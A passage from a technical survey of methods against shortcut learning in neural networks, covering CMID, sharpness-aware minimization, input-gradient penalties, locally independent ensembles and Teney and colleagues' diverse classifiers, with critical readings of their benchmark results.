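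The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in parentheses. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "not" are the shortcut.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) | 67.9 (82.4) | 57.4 (92.6) |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 (91.2) | 77.2 (85.1) | 70.2 (80.8) | 58.8 (92.5) |
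| Just Train Twice | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 72.6 (78.6) | 69.3 (91.1) |
| CMID | 84.3 (88.6) | 75.3 (84.5) | 71.5 (81.4) | 74.8 (84.2) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) | 69.9 (88.9) |

CMID is best on CivilComments, where it beats even Group DRO. On the other three datasets it is slightly or clearly behind Just Train Twice. It also lowers average accuracy by more than 8 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Vasudeva and colleagues used group labels on the validation set to choose settings, as researchers do for most methods in this field.

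The CMID paper describes the method as not very effective on CelebA, although it is 28 points above ERM in the paper's table. That caution is justified, because the better-tuned ERM of Puli and colleagues reached 72.8%, 2.5 points below CMID. CMID's gains over their ERM are 13.5 points on Waterbirds and 14.7 on CivilComments, so those results look more solid.

Results on less artificial shifts are mixed. On Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from several hospitals, CMID reached 77.9% accuracy at an unseen hospital, compared with 66.5% for ERM and 78.0% for Just Train Twice, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-9, CMID raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 32.6% to 35.5%, a gain of about one standard deviation.

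### Can the optimizer balance the features?

Changing the optimizer would be simpler than training a second model. Adam, RMSProp and Muon did not help on the stacked pictures, but sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is more promising. Before each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights increase the loss only slightly.

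Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, compare SAM with gradient descent on a simplified Transformer. The model sees input–output pairs from a random linear rule and has to predict the output for a new input. Here a feature is a direction in which the inputs vary, and λ is the amount of variation. The model learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Early in the learning of a feature, its weight v grows at a rate of

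- λ²v² under gradient descent
- λ²v² − (2ρ/√3)λ²v under SAM

Gangavarapu and colleagues prove that SAM makes the learning times of different features more even, as measured by their entropy, if ρ is small enough relative to the initial weights. In these equations, SAM slows the learning of every feature, and the times become more even because it slows the easy features slightly more. They write in the introduction, however, that SAM speeds up the learning of complex features.

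SAM may narrow the gap between learning times only slightly. In an example with two features, λ = 8 and λ = 1, both weights start at 0.1 and stop at 0.5 and 1 respectively, because the theory makes the final weight inversely proportional to the cube root of λ. Under gradient descent, the learning times are 0.125 and 9, a ratio of 72. Under SAM, with ρ at half the maximum the theorem allows, they are 0.18 and 12.8, a ratio of 70. Even at the maximum ρ, the ratio would only approach 64. These illustrative numbers come from the two equations, which cover only early training. In a second model, with equally strong features and fewer separate weight matrices, SAM speeds up learning.

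The features in this problem are also not redundant, because each direction improves the prediction and lowering the training loss eventually requires learning all of them. Learning them at a more even pace doesn't show that a model would learn a second feature that the loss doesn't require, as it must with the stacked pictures. I therefore consider this weak evidence that SAM helps against shortcuts.

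A variant of SAM also took over six times as long as AdamW, the usual optimizer, and twice the memory when Gangavarapu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. They therefore turned to the training data:

1. Train a small model, Pythia-70M, for a third of an epoch on MathInstruct, a set of 262,000 mathematics problems with answers.
2. Record the loss on every example at five checkpoints and cluster the resulting curves into two groups.
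3. Duplicate the examples in the group with higher loss, about 38% of the data, and fine-tune the larger model on the result.

They tested this on four language models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose by up to 18% in relative terms, with gains under both AdamW and Muon. The weakest models gained the most. Duplicating the same number of random examples did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and duplicating easy ones made the models worse, so the extra training steps don't explain the gains. Rephrased versions of the hard examples helped less than exact copies, and only about half of the rephrased versions turned out to be hard. The reported scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the checkpoints with the best average on the same benchmarks.

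This procedure changes how often the model sees examples in which simple features don't help, but not the optimizer's preference for those features. Just Train Twice and the reweighting in DeDiER work similarly and have the same weaknesses. An example can have a high loss even if it has an easy feature, and on data like the stacked pictures every example has one. The experiments on language models measured accuracy, which can't show why the duplicated examples were hard.

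## Input-gradient orthogonality and locally independent ensembles

OrthoP assumes that a model relies on the same few directions for every input, but a nonlinear network can rely on different parts of different inputs. The input gradient shows which parts matter for each input. It is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input value, so a large entry means that a small change to that value would noticeably change the prediction. Adding a penalty on these derivatives to the training loss makes it possible to control which parts of the input a network uses as well as what it predicts. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that penalizing the size of the whole input gradient can improve generalization.

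### Penalizing features that a person has marked

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this general penalty into one against particular features. A person fills in a table A, where A_nd = 1 means that input d should not matter for example n. The loss is

−Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual loss over classes k, the second penalizes the gradient at inputs marked irrelevant, and the third is weight decay. The penalty does not apply to relevant inputs, because nobody knows in advance how large their gradients should be.

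Their main image test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey patch to a random corner of each digit picture. The shade of the patch encodes the digit in training but is random at test. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% at test. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as on normal MNIST.

They set λ₁ so that the first two terms were roughly equal in size. Unlike the tuning of most methods so far, this rule needs no validation data from after the shift. But the penalty needs someone who knows the shortcut and can point to it in the input.

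For cases where nobody can specify in advance which inputs a network should ignore, "Right for the Right Reasons" proposes a procedure called find-another-explanation. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients for each example, and trains a new network with a penalty on its gradients at the marked inputs. Each further round marks more inputs. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round was enough to recover normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks had started to use the decoy patches again.

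The procedure also fails if the first network already uses every feature, because every feature is then forbidden. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) therefore trained several models at once and penalized similarity between their input gradients instead of forbidding features. This allowed two models to use the same inputs in different combinations.

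### Local independence

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, give the geometric version of the definition. Take an input x and look for the point x_g within a small distance ε where model g's output is highest. Model f is locally independent of g at x if

f(x_g) = f(x)

for every sufficiently small ε. In other words, the small change that raises g's output the most leaves f's output as it was. Other small changes may still alter both outputs. The two models are locally independent overall if this holds at every input.

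Finding x_g exactly would take a separate search for every example, but for small ε there is a shortcut:

1. The output of g rises fastest along its gradient, so x_g ≈ x + ε∇g(x).
2. To first order, f(x_g) ≈ f(x) + ε ∇f(x)·∇g(x).
3. The output of f therefore stays the same when ∇f(x)·∇g(x) = 0, which means that the two input gradients are at right angles.

The method penalizes the square of the cosine of the angle between the gradients,

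cos²(∇f, ∇g) = (∇f·∇g)² / (‖∇f‖² ‖∇g‖²)

which is 0 for gradients at right angles and 1 for parallel ones. Dividing by the lengths matters, because otherwise the models could lower the penalty just by making their outputs flatter. The full loss for a set of models f_m is

Σ_m E[−log p(y | f_m(x))] + λ Σ_{l≠m} E[cos²(∇f_m(x), ∇f_l(x))]

where E is the average over training examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues call this local independence training.

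The 2018 paper derived the same condition statistically. If you add tiny Gaussian noise to x, the resulting changes in the two outputs have a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between the input gradients. Their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − cos²), which is zero when the gradients are orthogonal. CMID also penalizes mutual information, but it compares two models' predictions across all the examples of a class, whereas local independence compares how they respond to changes around a single example.

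### Two features in a plane

Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and in training both are positive for one class and negative for the other. The training points are spread evenly over these two quadrants. A linear model a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ has the input gradient (a₁, a₂) everywhere. Two models trained separately with ERM both learn weights in the direction (1, 1), so the cosine similarity between their input gradients is 1.

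With the penalty, the two models must have orthogonal weight vectors and still classify the training points correctly. A model with one positive and one negative weight misclassifies some points, and two models without negative weights are orthogonal only if they use no feature in common. The only solution without errors is therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each model uses one feature. The models agree on all the training data and disagree wherever the two features have opposite signs, for example at (2, −1).

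Averaging the two models gives (½, ½), the same classifier as ERM, so in this example the pair helps OOD accuracy only if you know which model to keep.

The 2018 experiments began with this case, a rotated version of it, and a nonlinear one where the labels followed the sign of both 2xy and x² − y². In each case, ordinary networks learned a blend of the two functions, while local independence training recovered the separate functions fairly well. In a larger test with eight inputs, any one of four rules was enough to determine the label, and each rule used its own two inputs. Logistic regression scored 99% in training but between 49% and 75% against individual rules. Four networks trained for local independence each closely matched one of the rules.

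These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about simplicity bias. In the plane, the two functions in each pair are rotations of each other, so they are equally simple, and the ordinary networks used both. The true functions also have orthogonal gradients everywhere, which is the property the method is designed to find. The networks of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, ignored the vehicle altogether, so a penalty would have to make one model learn it from scratch.

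### Why there need not be a trade-off

Older methods usually define diversity by the models' predictions on the training points. Negative correlation learning, for example, trains several models together and penalizes both their errors and the similarity of their predictions. Two models that are right on every training point must agree there, so rewarding disagreement pulls at least one of them away from the labels.

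Local independence training penalizes models for similarity in how their outputs change around a point, not for similarity in the outputs themselves. Two models can therefore both be correct at the same input and still have orthogonal gradients there. For this reason, Ross and colleagues claim that diversity and accuracy conflict only as much as the dataset requires.

They compared the two methods on two-dimensional data with gaps that allowed several perfect classifiers. Negative correlation learning produced two identical models when the weight λ on its diversity term was small, and one of the models only guessed when λ was 2 or more. They got different models only by searching for the largest λ that kept both at least 90% accurate, and these models differed in where they placed the boundary within the training data, not in how they extrapolated outside it. Local independence training produced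 clearly different boundaries even at very low λ, and continued to do so as λ grew.

I would read the claim narrowly, because the dataset limits how many locally independent models are possible. Data with D input dimensions support at most D such models, and only one if the data fully determine the boundary. Complete orthogonality reduced accuracy slightly on one of the synthetic datasets, and on the hospital data described below, the accuracy of the individual models fell steadily as λ rose. The method is easier to tune than negative correlation learning, whose useful range of λ was very narrow, but there is still a trade-off between accuracy and orthogonality.

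### Results on real data

Ross and colleagues then trained small networks with one hidden layer on five standard classification datasets. The baselines were random restarts (the same network trained from different starting points), bagging (each model sees a random resample of the data), AdaBoost (each new model concentrates on earlier models' mistakes), negative correlation learning, and amended cross-entropy, which also rewards different predictions on the training data. They tried ensembles of 2 to 13 models and repeated every setting ten times.

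To create a distribution shift, they standardized the inputs, trained on the half of the examples closest to the origin, and tested on the rest. The table gives the AUC on this task and the average correlation between the errors of two models in an ensemble.

| Dataset | AUC, random restarts | AUC, best other baseline | AUC, local independence | Error correlation, random restarts | Error correlation, local independence |
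|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The ensembles were much more diverse on all five datasets, but AUC rose substantially on only two. It did not improve on Sonar, and the difference of 0.01 on SPECTF is small relative to a standard deviation of 0.05. With random data splits instead, the methods performed almost equally, except on Ionosphere (0.98 against 0.95 for random restarts).

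There are two reasons not to treat these results as evidence about shortcuts. First, the validation examples also came from the far half of the data, so λ and the ensemble size were tuned to the shift, for the baselines as well. Second, examples far from the origin are unfamiliar, but no feature in them was chosen to predict the wrong label. Averaging models that extrapolate differently should help with unfamiliar examples for the same reason it helped OrthoP with noise.

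The second real-data test was predicting in-hospital deaths in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, from laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics. With the full dataset of just over a million patient visits, every method had an AUC between 0.750 and 0.753, and tuning most often chose the weakest available penalty for local independence training. With only 1,000 training examples, local independence training had an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.697 for negative correlation learning, 0.690 for bagging and 0.684 for random restarts. This is consistent with the method helping when the problem is underspecified, since more classifiers fit a small sample well.

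The individual models were also useful. Ordinary networks had associated high creatinine with a slightly lower risk of death, which confused intensive-care doctors because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. In a locally independent pair, one model associated it with higher risk, as expected. The ordinary networks had apparently been relying on blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney failure that tends to rise with creatinine. Here a doctor's knowledge served as the side information missing from the labels.

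The method took about 1.5 times as long as random restarts because training has to differentiate the input gradients. It gave inconsistent results with sigmoid and tanh activations, and it is sensitive to input scaling, so the inputs need to be standardized first. A more serious problem, particularly with images, is that the models' gradients can be orthogonal because of directions in which the data never vary, so the models can still make the same predictions on every real input.

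### Independent factors without orthogonal gradients

Orthogonal input gradients may be the wrong target even when the data vary in every direction. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) calls two hidden factors behind an input, such as the object and the background in a photograph, orthogonal if they are independent given the label and a smooth, invertible map turns the pair into the input. Ideally, a second model would use only the factor that the first one doesn't, but the paper shows that the best possible classifiers for two such factors need not have orthogonal input gradients.

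Their counterexample has factors with several dimensions, but one dimension each is enough to see the problem. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z₁ and z₂ each equal y plus independent noise of variance 1. The model doesn't see the factors. It sees

x₁ = z₁ − z₂ and x₂ = z₂

The best classifier based on z₁ alone has log-odds 2z₁ = 2(x₁ + x₂), so its input gradient points along (1, 1). The best classifier based on z₂ has log-odds 2x₂, so its gradient points along (0, 1). The squared cosine between the gradients is 0.5, so local independence training penalizes this pair of classifiers, even though it is the pair the method should find.

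Suppose we fix the first classifier and train a second one with a very strong penalty. The second has to point along (−1, 1), which means it uses x₂ − x₁ = 2z₂ − z₁. This classifier is right 67% of the time, while the one based on z₂ is right 84% of the time. It also still depends on z₁, now with the sign reversed. (These figures are calculated from the small example and do not come from the paper.)

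In their full version, Xu and colleagues subtract the second factor from part of the first and then pass the result through an arbitrary smooth invertible function g. They prove that the gradients of the two ideal classifiers are orthogonal only if the means of the factors happen to be, in the dimensions that the subtraction mixes. A second proposition says that the penalty can prefer a worse kind of partner. In their numerical case, with three dimensions for the first factor and two for the second, the input gradients point in these directions:

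| Classifier | Input gradient | Squared cosine with the first classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier, uses all of z₁ | (2, 5, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Ideal partner, uses z₂ | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.0625 |
| Rival, uses two of the three dimensions of z₁ | (−1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |

The rival is exactly as accurate as the ideal partner and has a lower penalty, so the loss prefers it, although it repeats information that the first classifier already uses. (The matrix printed in the paper has to be transposed to give these values.)

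They present this as a nonlinear problem, but g is linear in that numerical case, and the small example has no g. The right angle is lost because the inputs mix the factors in a way that doesn't preserve angles. Standardizing each input separately doesn't help in the small example, because x₁ and x₂ already have the same variance. A linear change of coordinates that makes the variation within each class equal in all directions restores the right angle. When g is nonlinear, a single such change generally won't work everywhere.

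Ross and colleagues partly anticipated this in their 2018 paper. They suggested learning a compact representation of the inputs and applying the penalty there, and expected the method to work if the representation separated the factors up to an angle-preserving transformation. The counterexample shows what can happen when that condition isn't met. Columns in a hospital table may come reasonably close to meeting it, but there's little reason to expect that pixels do.

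### Dividing out the first classifier

The alternative that Xu and colleagues propose works with predictions and needs no gradients. It takes a first classifier w₁, which uses only the factor to be removed, and a full classifier w, trained with ERM, which should use everything. The new classifier gives class i a probability proportional to

p(i) · w(x)_i / w₁(x)_i

where p(i) is the share of class i in the data. This works because the factors are independent given the label. The probability density of an input within a class is then the density of the first factor, times that of the second, times a term for the map from factors to inputs. That last term is the same for every class and cancels when you compare two classes. Dividing by w₁ removes the first factor, and only the second is left.

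With two equally common classes, this amounts to subtracting log-odds. In the small example, the full classifier's log-odds are 2(x₁ + x₂) + 2x₂ and the first classifier's are 2(x₁ + x₂). Subtracting leaves 2x₂, the ideal classifier for z₂. This method doesn't require choosing a penalty strength, an advantage Xu and colleagues stress because they regard gradient penalties as a direct trade-off between diversity and accuracy.

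They tested the method on fairness, among other tasks, by dividing out a classifier that used only a sensitive attribute. On a dataset of adults' incomes, with gender as the attribute, a measure of the difference in error rates between groups fell from 0.20 to 0.12, while accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.6%. On a dataset of credit decisions, with age as the attribute, the measure fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and accuracy from 76.0% to 75.4%. The adjustment required no training beyond the ordinary classifier. However, a method that trains for fairness did better on both counts on the income data, with a difference of 0.07 and an accuracy of 84.0%.

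The method is demanding to apply to shortcuts. It must be given a classifier that uses only the shortcut, and every class must have nonzero probability for every input. The stacked pictures violate the second requirement because the digit alone determines the class. The full classifier must also use both factors, but ERM on the stacked pictures produces a classifier that uses only the digit, so dividing out the digit would leave no information about the vehicle. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity bias can cause this problem. They suggest training the full classifier with methods such as local independence training, but that would bring back the gradient penalty whose target their own counterexample calls into question.

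## Input-gradient diversity in image recognition

Ross and colleagues tested local independence mostly on tables of numbers, with features that ordinary networks already used. Images are a harder test, because when a picture stacks a digit and a truck, a network that learns to use the digit ignores the truck completely. In 2021, Teney and colleagues applied a very similar penalty, developed independently, to images. They train dozens of classifiers in the hope that at least one uses the right feature. Choosing that classifier is a separate step that needs side information.

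### Many classifiers, one set of features

All the classifiers read the same list of features h = f(x), where x is the image and f is a feature extractor, such as a pretrained ResNet. Each classifier g_i is a small network with two hidden layers. The penalty measures the similarity of two classifiers at h by the dot product of their gradients:

δ_ij(h) = ∇g_i*(h) · ∇g_j*(h)

Here g_i* is the classifier's highest class score, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to h. Training minimizes

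Σ_i R(g_i) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k δ_ij(h_k)

where R is the usual classification loss and k runs over the training examples.

Unlike the squared cosine in local independence training, a dot product keeps falling as the gradients turn past perpendicular toward opposite directions. A positive dot product also falls when the gradients get shorter. Only the classification loss limits these effects. Teney and colleagues tried cosine distances and several other measures, but none worked better.

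Their argument for comparing gradients uses a first-order approximation. Let h₀ be a training example and h a new input near it. Then

g_i(h) ≈ g_i(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇g_i*(h₀)

All the classifiers have to fit the label at h₀, so the first term is about the same for each of them. The penalty makes the second term differ, so the predictions diverge as h moves away from h₀. This only works if new inputs differ from h₀ in directions where the gradients differ.

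Because of simplicity bias, ERM already finds the simplest predictor that fits the data, so a set of predictors that differ from it must include more complex ones.

The classifiers have to train at the same time. Teney and colleagues tried hard to train them one after another, but each new model was only marginally different from the last. On pictures with a digit, it would switch to another pixel of the digit and never to another part of the image. They report that the *Right for the Right Reasons* team told them privately that sequential training fails in most cases. Yunis's projection method did get models to use the vehicles after many rounds, perhaps because it blocks whole directions in every layer.

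### Collages of four images

For the main test, Teney and colleagues extended the stacked collages to four blocks: a handwritten 0 or 1 (MNIST), a photographed house number 0 or 1 (SVHN), a pullover or a coat (Fashion-MNIST), and a car or a truck (CIFAR-10). In the 51,200 training collages, every block predicted the label perfectly. Each of four test sets kept one block informative and randomized the other three. The classifiers took shrunken grayscale images as input, without a pretrained feature extractor.

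The table gives accuracy in percent. For the upper bound, the researchers trained the same kind of network on collages in which only the block in question was informative.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| 32 models with spectral decoupling | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 62.4 |
| 8 diversified models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
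| 32 diversified models | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| 96 diversified models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

A model that classifies the digit perfectly and guesses on everything else would average 62.5%, so the ordinary models learned only the digit. Spectral decoupling did not change this, which is what the two-weight example would suggest.

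Each entry for a set of models is the score of the best model on that test, so the 78.5% is an average over four different models, and no single model comes close to it. In a set of 32, the model that was best on house numbers scored 79.3% on them but only about 51% on digits and on vehicles. The best of the 96 models on vehicles scored 61.7%, and someone who wanted a vehicle classifier would need a way to identify that model.

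Luck in picking the best model explains very little of the gain. With 10,240 test images, the accuracy of a model that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so the best of 96 such models would score about 51%. The diversified models had clearly learned about all four blocks. Simplicity bias still affected which blocks they used, since more of the models relied on the digits and the clothes than on the other two blocks.

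### Activities and drawing styles

The gains on real images were much smaller. For Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on frozen features from a pretrained ResNet-50. They multiplied each gradient by the features before comparing it with the others, which worked better with ResNet features. The table shows percent accuracy at recognizing activities in unfamiliar places.

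| Training | Average model | Ensemble of all 64 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradients | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Gradient diversity | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

The best diversified model beats the best ordinary one by 2.2 points but spectral decoupling by only 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. A plain penalty on gradient size also reaches 67.0%. Since the dot product falls when gradients shrink, part of the benefit may be unrelated to diversity. The method's clearest advantage over the alternatives is in the ensemble, where it leads spectral decoupling by 0.9 points.

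A better baseline improved accuracy on BAR more than any of the penalties did. Teney and colleagues raised the accuracy of ordinary training from the previously published 51.9% to 62.0% by tuning a small network on the same kind of features. They also chose the strength of every penalty on the test set, because they found no reliable way to choose it without shifted data. SIFER's 1.4-point lead on BAR without shifted images may understate its advantage, because the 64.4% score it was compared with exactly matches the average for gradient diversity in the table above, which was tuned on the test set.

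The average model's improvement is a little surprising, since extra diversity could just as well produce more bad models. Teney and colleagues explain that ordinary training produces models at the simple end of the range, so diversity can only add complexity, and more complex models happen to do better on BAR. They stress that this benefit is not general. By contrast, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, studied how image generators handle new combinations of familiar things. They found that the model that behaves as people expect is typically the simplest one consistent with the training data. On such a task, pushing models away from the simplest solution should make most of them worse.

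PACS contains images of seven object classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth. Teney and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with standard training, froze it and trained 64 classifiers on its features. With the diversity penalty, accuracy averaged over the four styles rose from 82.9% to 84.2% for the best model and from 82.0% to 82.9% for the average model. Accuracy improved most on cartoons (2.4 points) and did not improve on photographs. The penalty also made accuracy vary far more between models, in both directions.

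They compared their method with other penalties on only one test style, art paintings, which they had also used to develop the method. The best model with spectral decoupling scored 85.2%, slightly below the best ordinary model (85.7%), while the best diversified model reached 86.8%.

These are small differences between models chosen by their test accuracy, so Teney and colleagues checked the chosen models on a second dataset, VLCS. Without further training, the models that did best on art paintings had to detect horses and people in VLCS photographs. The AUC was 0.746 for both the ordinary model and the one with spectral decoupling, and 0.797 for the diversified one. This is better evidence than the PACS scores because nobody chose the models by their VLCS results, but it is only one comparison on two classes.

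### Different gradients, identical predictions

Needing 96 models to cover four features is wasteful, and the reason is a gap in the argument from the first-order approximation. Suppose the inputs have three entries and x₃ is zero in all data, in training and afterwards. Take two models:

x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃

Their gradients are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), whose dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. The penalty therefore treats them as fully independent, yet both always output x₁. In the approximation, the third entry of h − h₀ is zero, so the difference between the gradients never affects the predictions.

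The problem grows with the number of unused directions. With k of them, up to k + 1 linear models can all output x₁ and still have gradients at right angles to one another. The shrunken collages have 256 pixels, but the data vary in only about 24 dimensions. If those dimensions formed a flat subspace, more than 200 models could make identical predictions and still have gradients at right angles.

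Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, address this by also penalizing the part of each gradient that points away from the data. Natural images fill only a small region of the space of all possible pixel grids, and the researchers call this region the data manifold. Their added loss is

‖P∇f(x) − ∇f(x)‖²

where P projects a gradient onto the directions in which the data vary near x. In the example, P sets the third entry to zero, so each model pays a loss of 1 for using x₃. If both models drop x₃, their gradients become identical and the independence penalty is at its maximum. One of them then has to turn to x₂, provided that x₂ also predicts the label.

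The researchers build P from unlabelled images, either by keeping the top principal components, which assumes a flat manifold, or by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. For the independence penalty, they went back to the squared cosine. Ross and colleagues had suggested comparing gradients after projecting the data, but this was too hard to optimize with nonlinear classifiers, and only the squared cosine, a softer penalty, worked with them.

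The researchers then assign each pixel of a training image to the model with the largest gradient at that pixel and show the other models random values there. The penalties are no longer necessary to keep the models different, so the researchers switch them off and fine-tune each model on its own pixels. Finally, they pool the pixels of the two models with the best accuracy on shifted validation data, train a new model on the result, and repeat this as long as accuracy improves.

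The new penalty does not help with the counterexample of Xu and colleagues, where the input mixes two factors at an angle. The data there vary in every direction, so the projection does not change the gradients.

### Fewer models

Teney and colleagues tested the new method on the collages. The table shows the average over the four tests, again with the best model for each. The researchers shrank the images differently and adjusted their contrast, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

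| Training | Number of models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 62.5% |
| Dot-product penalty | 8 | 64.2% |
| Dot-product penalty | 128 | 79.2% |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Squared cosine and manifold penalty | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, with fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
| The same, with three rounds of pooling | 8 | 85.4% |
| Upper bound | | 85.5% |

With only the independence penalty, each model relied on one or a few pixels, which is an easy way to make gradients orthogonal. With the manifold penalty, the gradients covered whole blocks of the collage, even though the architecture of these fully connected networks does not encode which pixels are neighbours. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the remaining gain, and pooling adds little.

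The method uses information that the 2021 version did not need. The researchers learned the manifold from the training and test images combined, without labels. The test images include collages whose blocks disagree, such as a 0 with a truck, while the training images never do. The projection therefore reflects that the blocks can vary separately. Someone with only the training collages would have to learn the manifold from data in which all four blocks change class together, and the results do not show how well the method works in that case.

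The 2021 paper left open how many models to train. With too few, a single model may mix core features and shortcuts, and with too many, each model may hold only a fragment of the core feature. Training more than 64 seemed to help, but the researchers had no rule for choosing the number. The 2022 paper provides a rule by tightening the limit of Ross and colleagues, from one model per input dimension to one per dimension in which the data vary. Distances between neighbouring images gave an estimate of 23.8 such dimensions for the collages. Any number of models from 4 to 24 worked well, and accuracy fell beyond 24, as the rule predicts. When the data support fewer independent models than the limit allows, the classification loss stays high for some of the models. Teney and colleagues suggest watching for this, though they have not tested it thoroughly.

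### Tumour slides and questions about photographs

On the tumour images of Camelyon17, the researchers fitted 12 linear classifiers to frozen features from a network already trained on the task. Ordinary training reached 68.4% on the unseen hospital. The best classifier reached 74.6% with the independence penalty, 81.6% when the researchers also projected the gradients onto the top principal components, and 82.5% after fine-tuning and pooling.

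Those figures come from one of the ten pretrained networks that the benchmark provides. Across all ten, the full method's gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points and averaged 6.8. The headline gain of 14.1 was the second largest. Results after the full method ranged from 63.7% to 84.3%. As with last-layer retraining, the result depends on what the frozen network has already learned.

The shared extractor cannot be trained with the same penalty, because it could copy one feature into several channels and give each classifier its own copy. The gradients would then be orthogonal even though the extractor had learned nothing new. The 2021 experiments also used frozen extractors or none.

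The best classifier for the validation hospital was usually not the best for the test hospital, so testing on shifted data from one hospital is not a reliable way to choose a classifier for another. A small labelled sample from the test hospital would be enough to make the choice. When the researchers held out 1% of its images, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.999 with accuracy on the rest.

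They also tested the method on yes/no questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, using frozen image features. With three models, the best score on questions with rare answers rose from 66.5% to 72.5%, and the models used somewhat different parts of the pictures. The same set-up did not help on the full dataset, where answers can be any word. Accuracy on rare answers was 35.6% with ordinary training and 33.8% to 35.2% with the penalties.

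### Transformers and pretrained models

A variant that takes less compute encourages diversity within a single model. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them with parallel units called attention heads, each of which can draw on different patches. In *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) compute a separate input gradient for each head and penalize the squared similarity between these gradients. They hoped the transformer's structure would rule out the single-pixel solutions that independent networks had found.

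On Waterbirds, the penalty raised accuracy on shifted data from 83.4% with ordinary training to 83.9%, a difference within the standard deviation. Using only the best head, chosen with labelled shifted data, gave 85.7% for the ordinary transformer and 88.0% for the diversified one. Combining the penalty with head selection also worked best on stacked pictures, where accuracy rose from 56.9% to 70.1%. This test was easier than the original because the digit matched the vehicle in only 90% of the training images. Most heads in the diversified model had specialized in either the digit or the vehicle, which is why dropping heads is useful.

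Other recent work compares networks by their internal representations. Teney and colleagues rejected this approach in 2021 because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, which makes comparing activations one by one meaningless. The CKA penalty that Yunis uses avoids this problem because it compares pairs of examples, and the result does not depend on the order of the units. Yunis builds on 2023 work by Zhang and Bottou, who compared a large network with a set of narrower networks that had the same total number of weights. The two did about equally well on familiar data, but the set's features were substantially better on a related task with shifted data.

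Gradient diversity has also reappeared in test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network to new images without labels. Common methods change only the normalization layers, which rescale activations, to make the network's predictions more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), including Teney and Abbasnejad, show that solutions with very different accuracy can satisfy this objective. Five runs of one such method on blurred photographs ended with nearly the same confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

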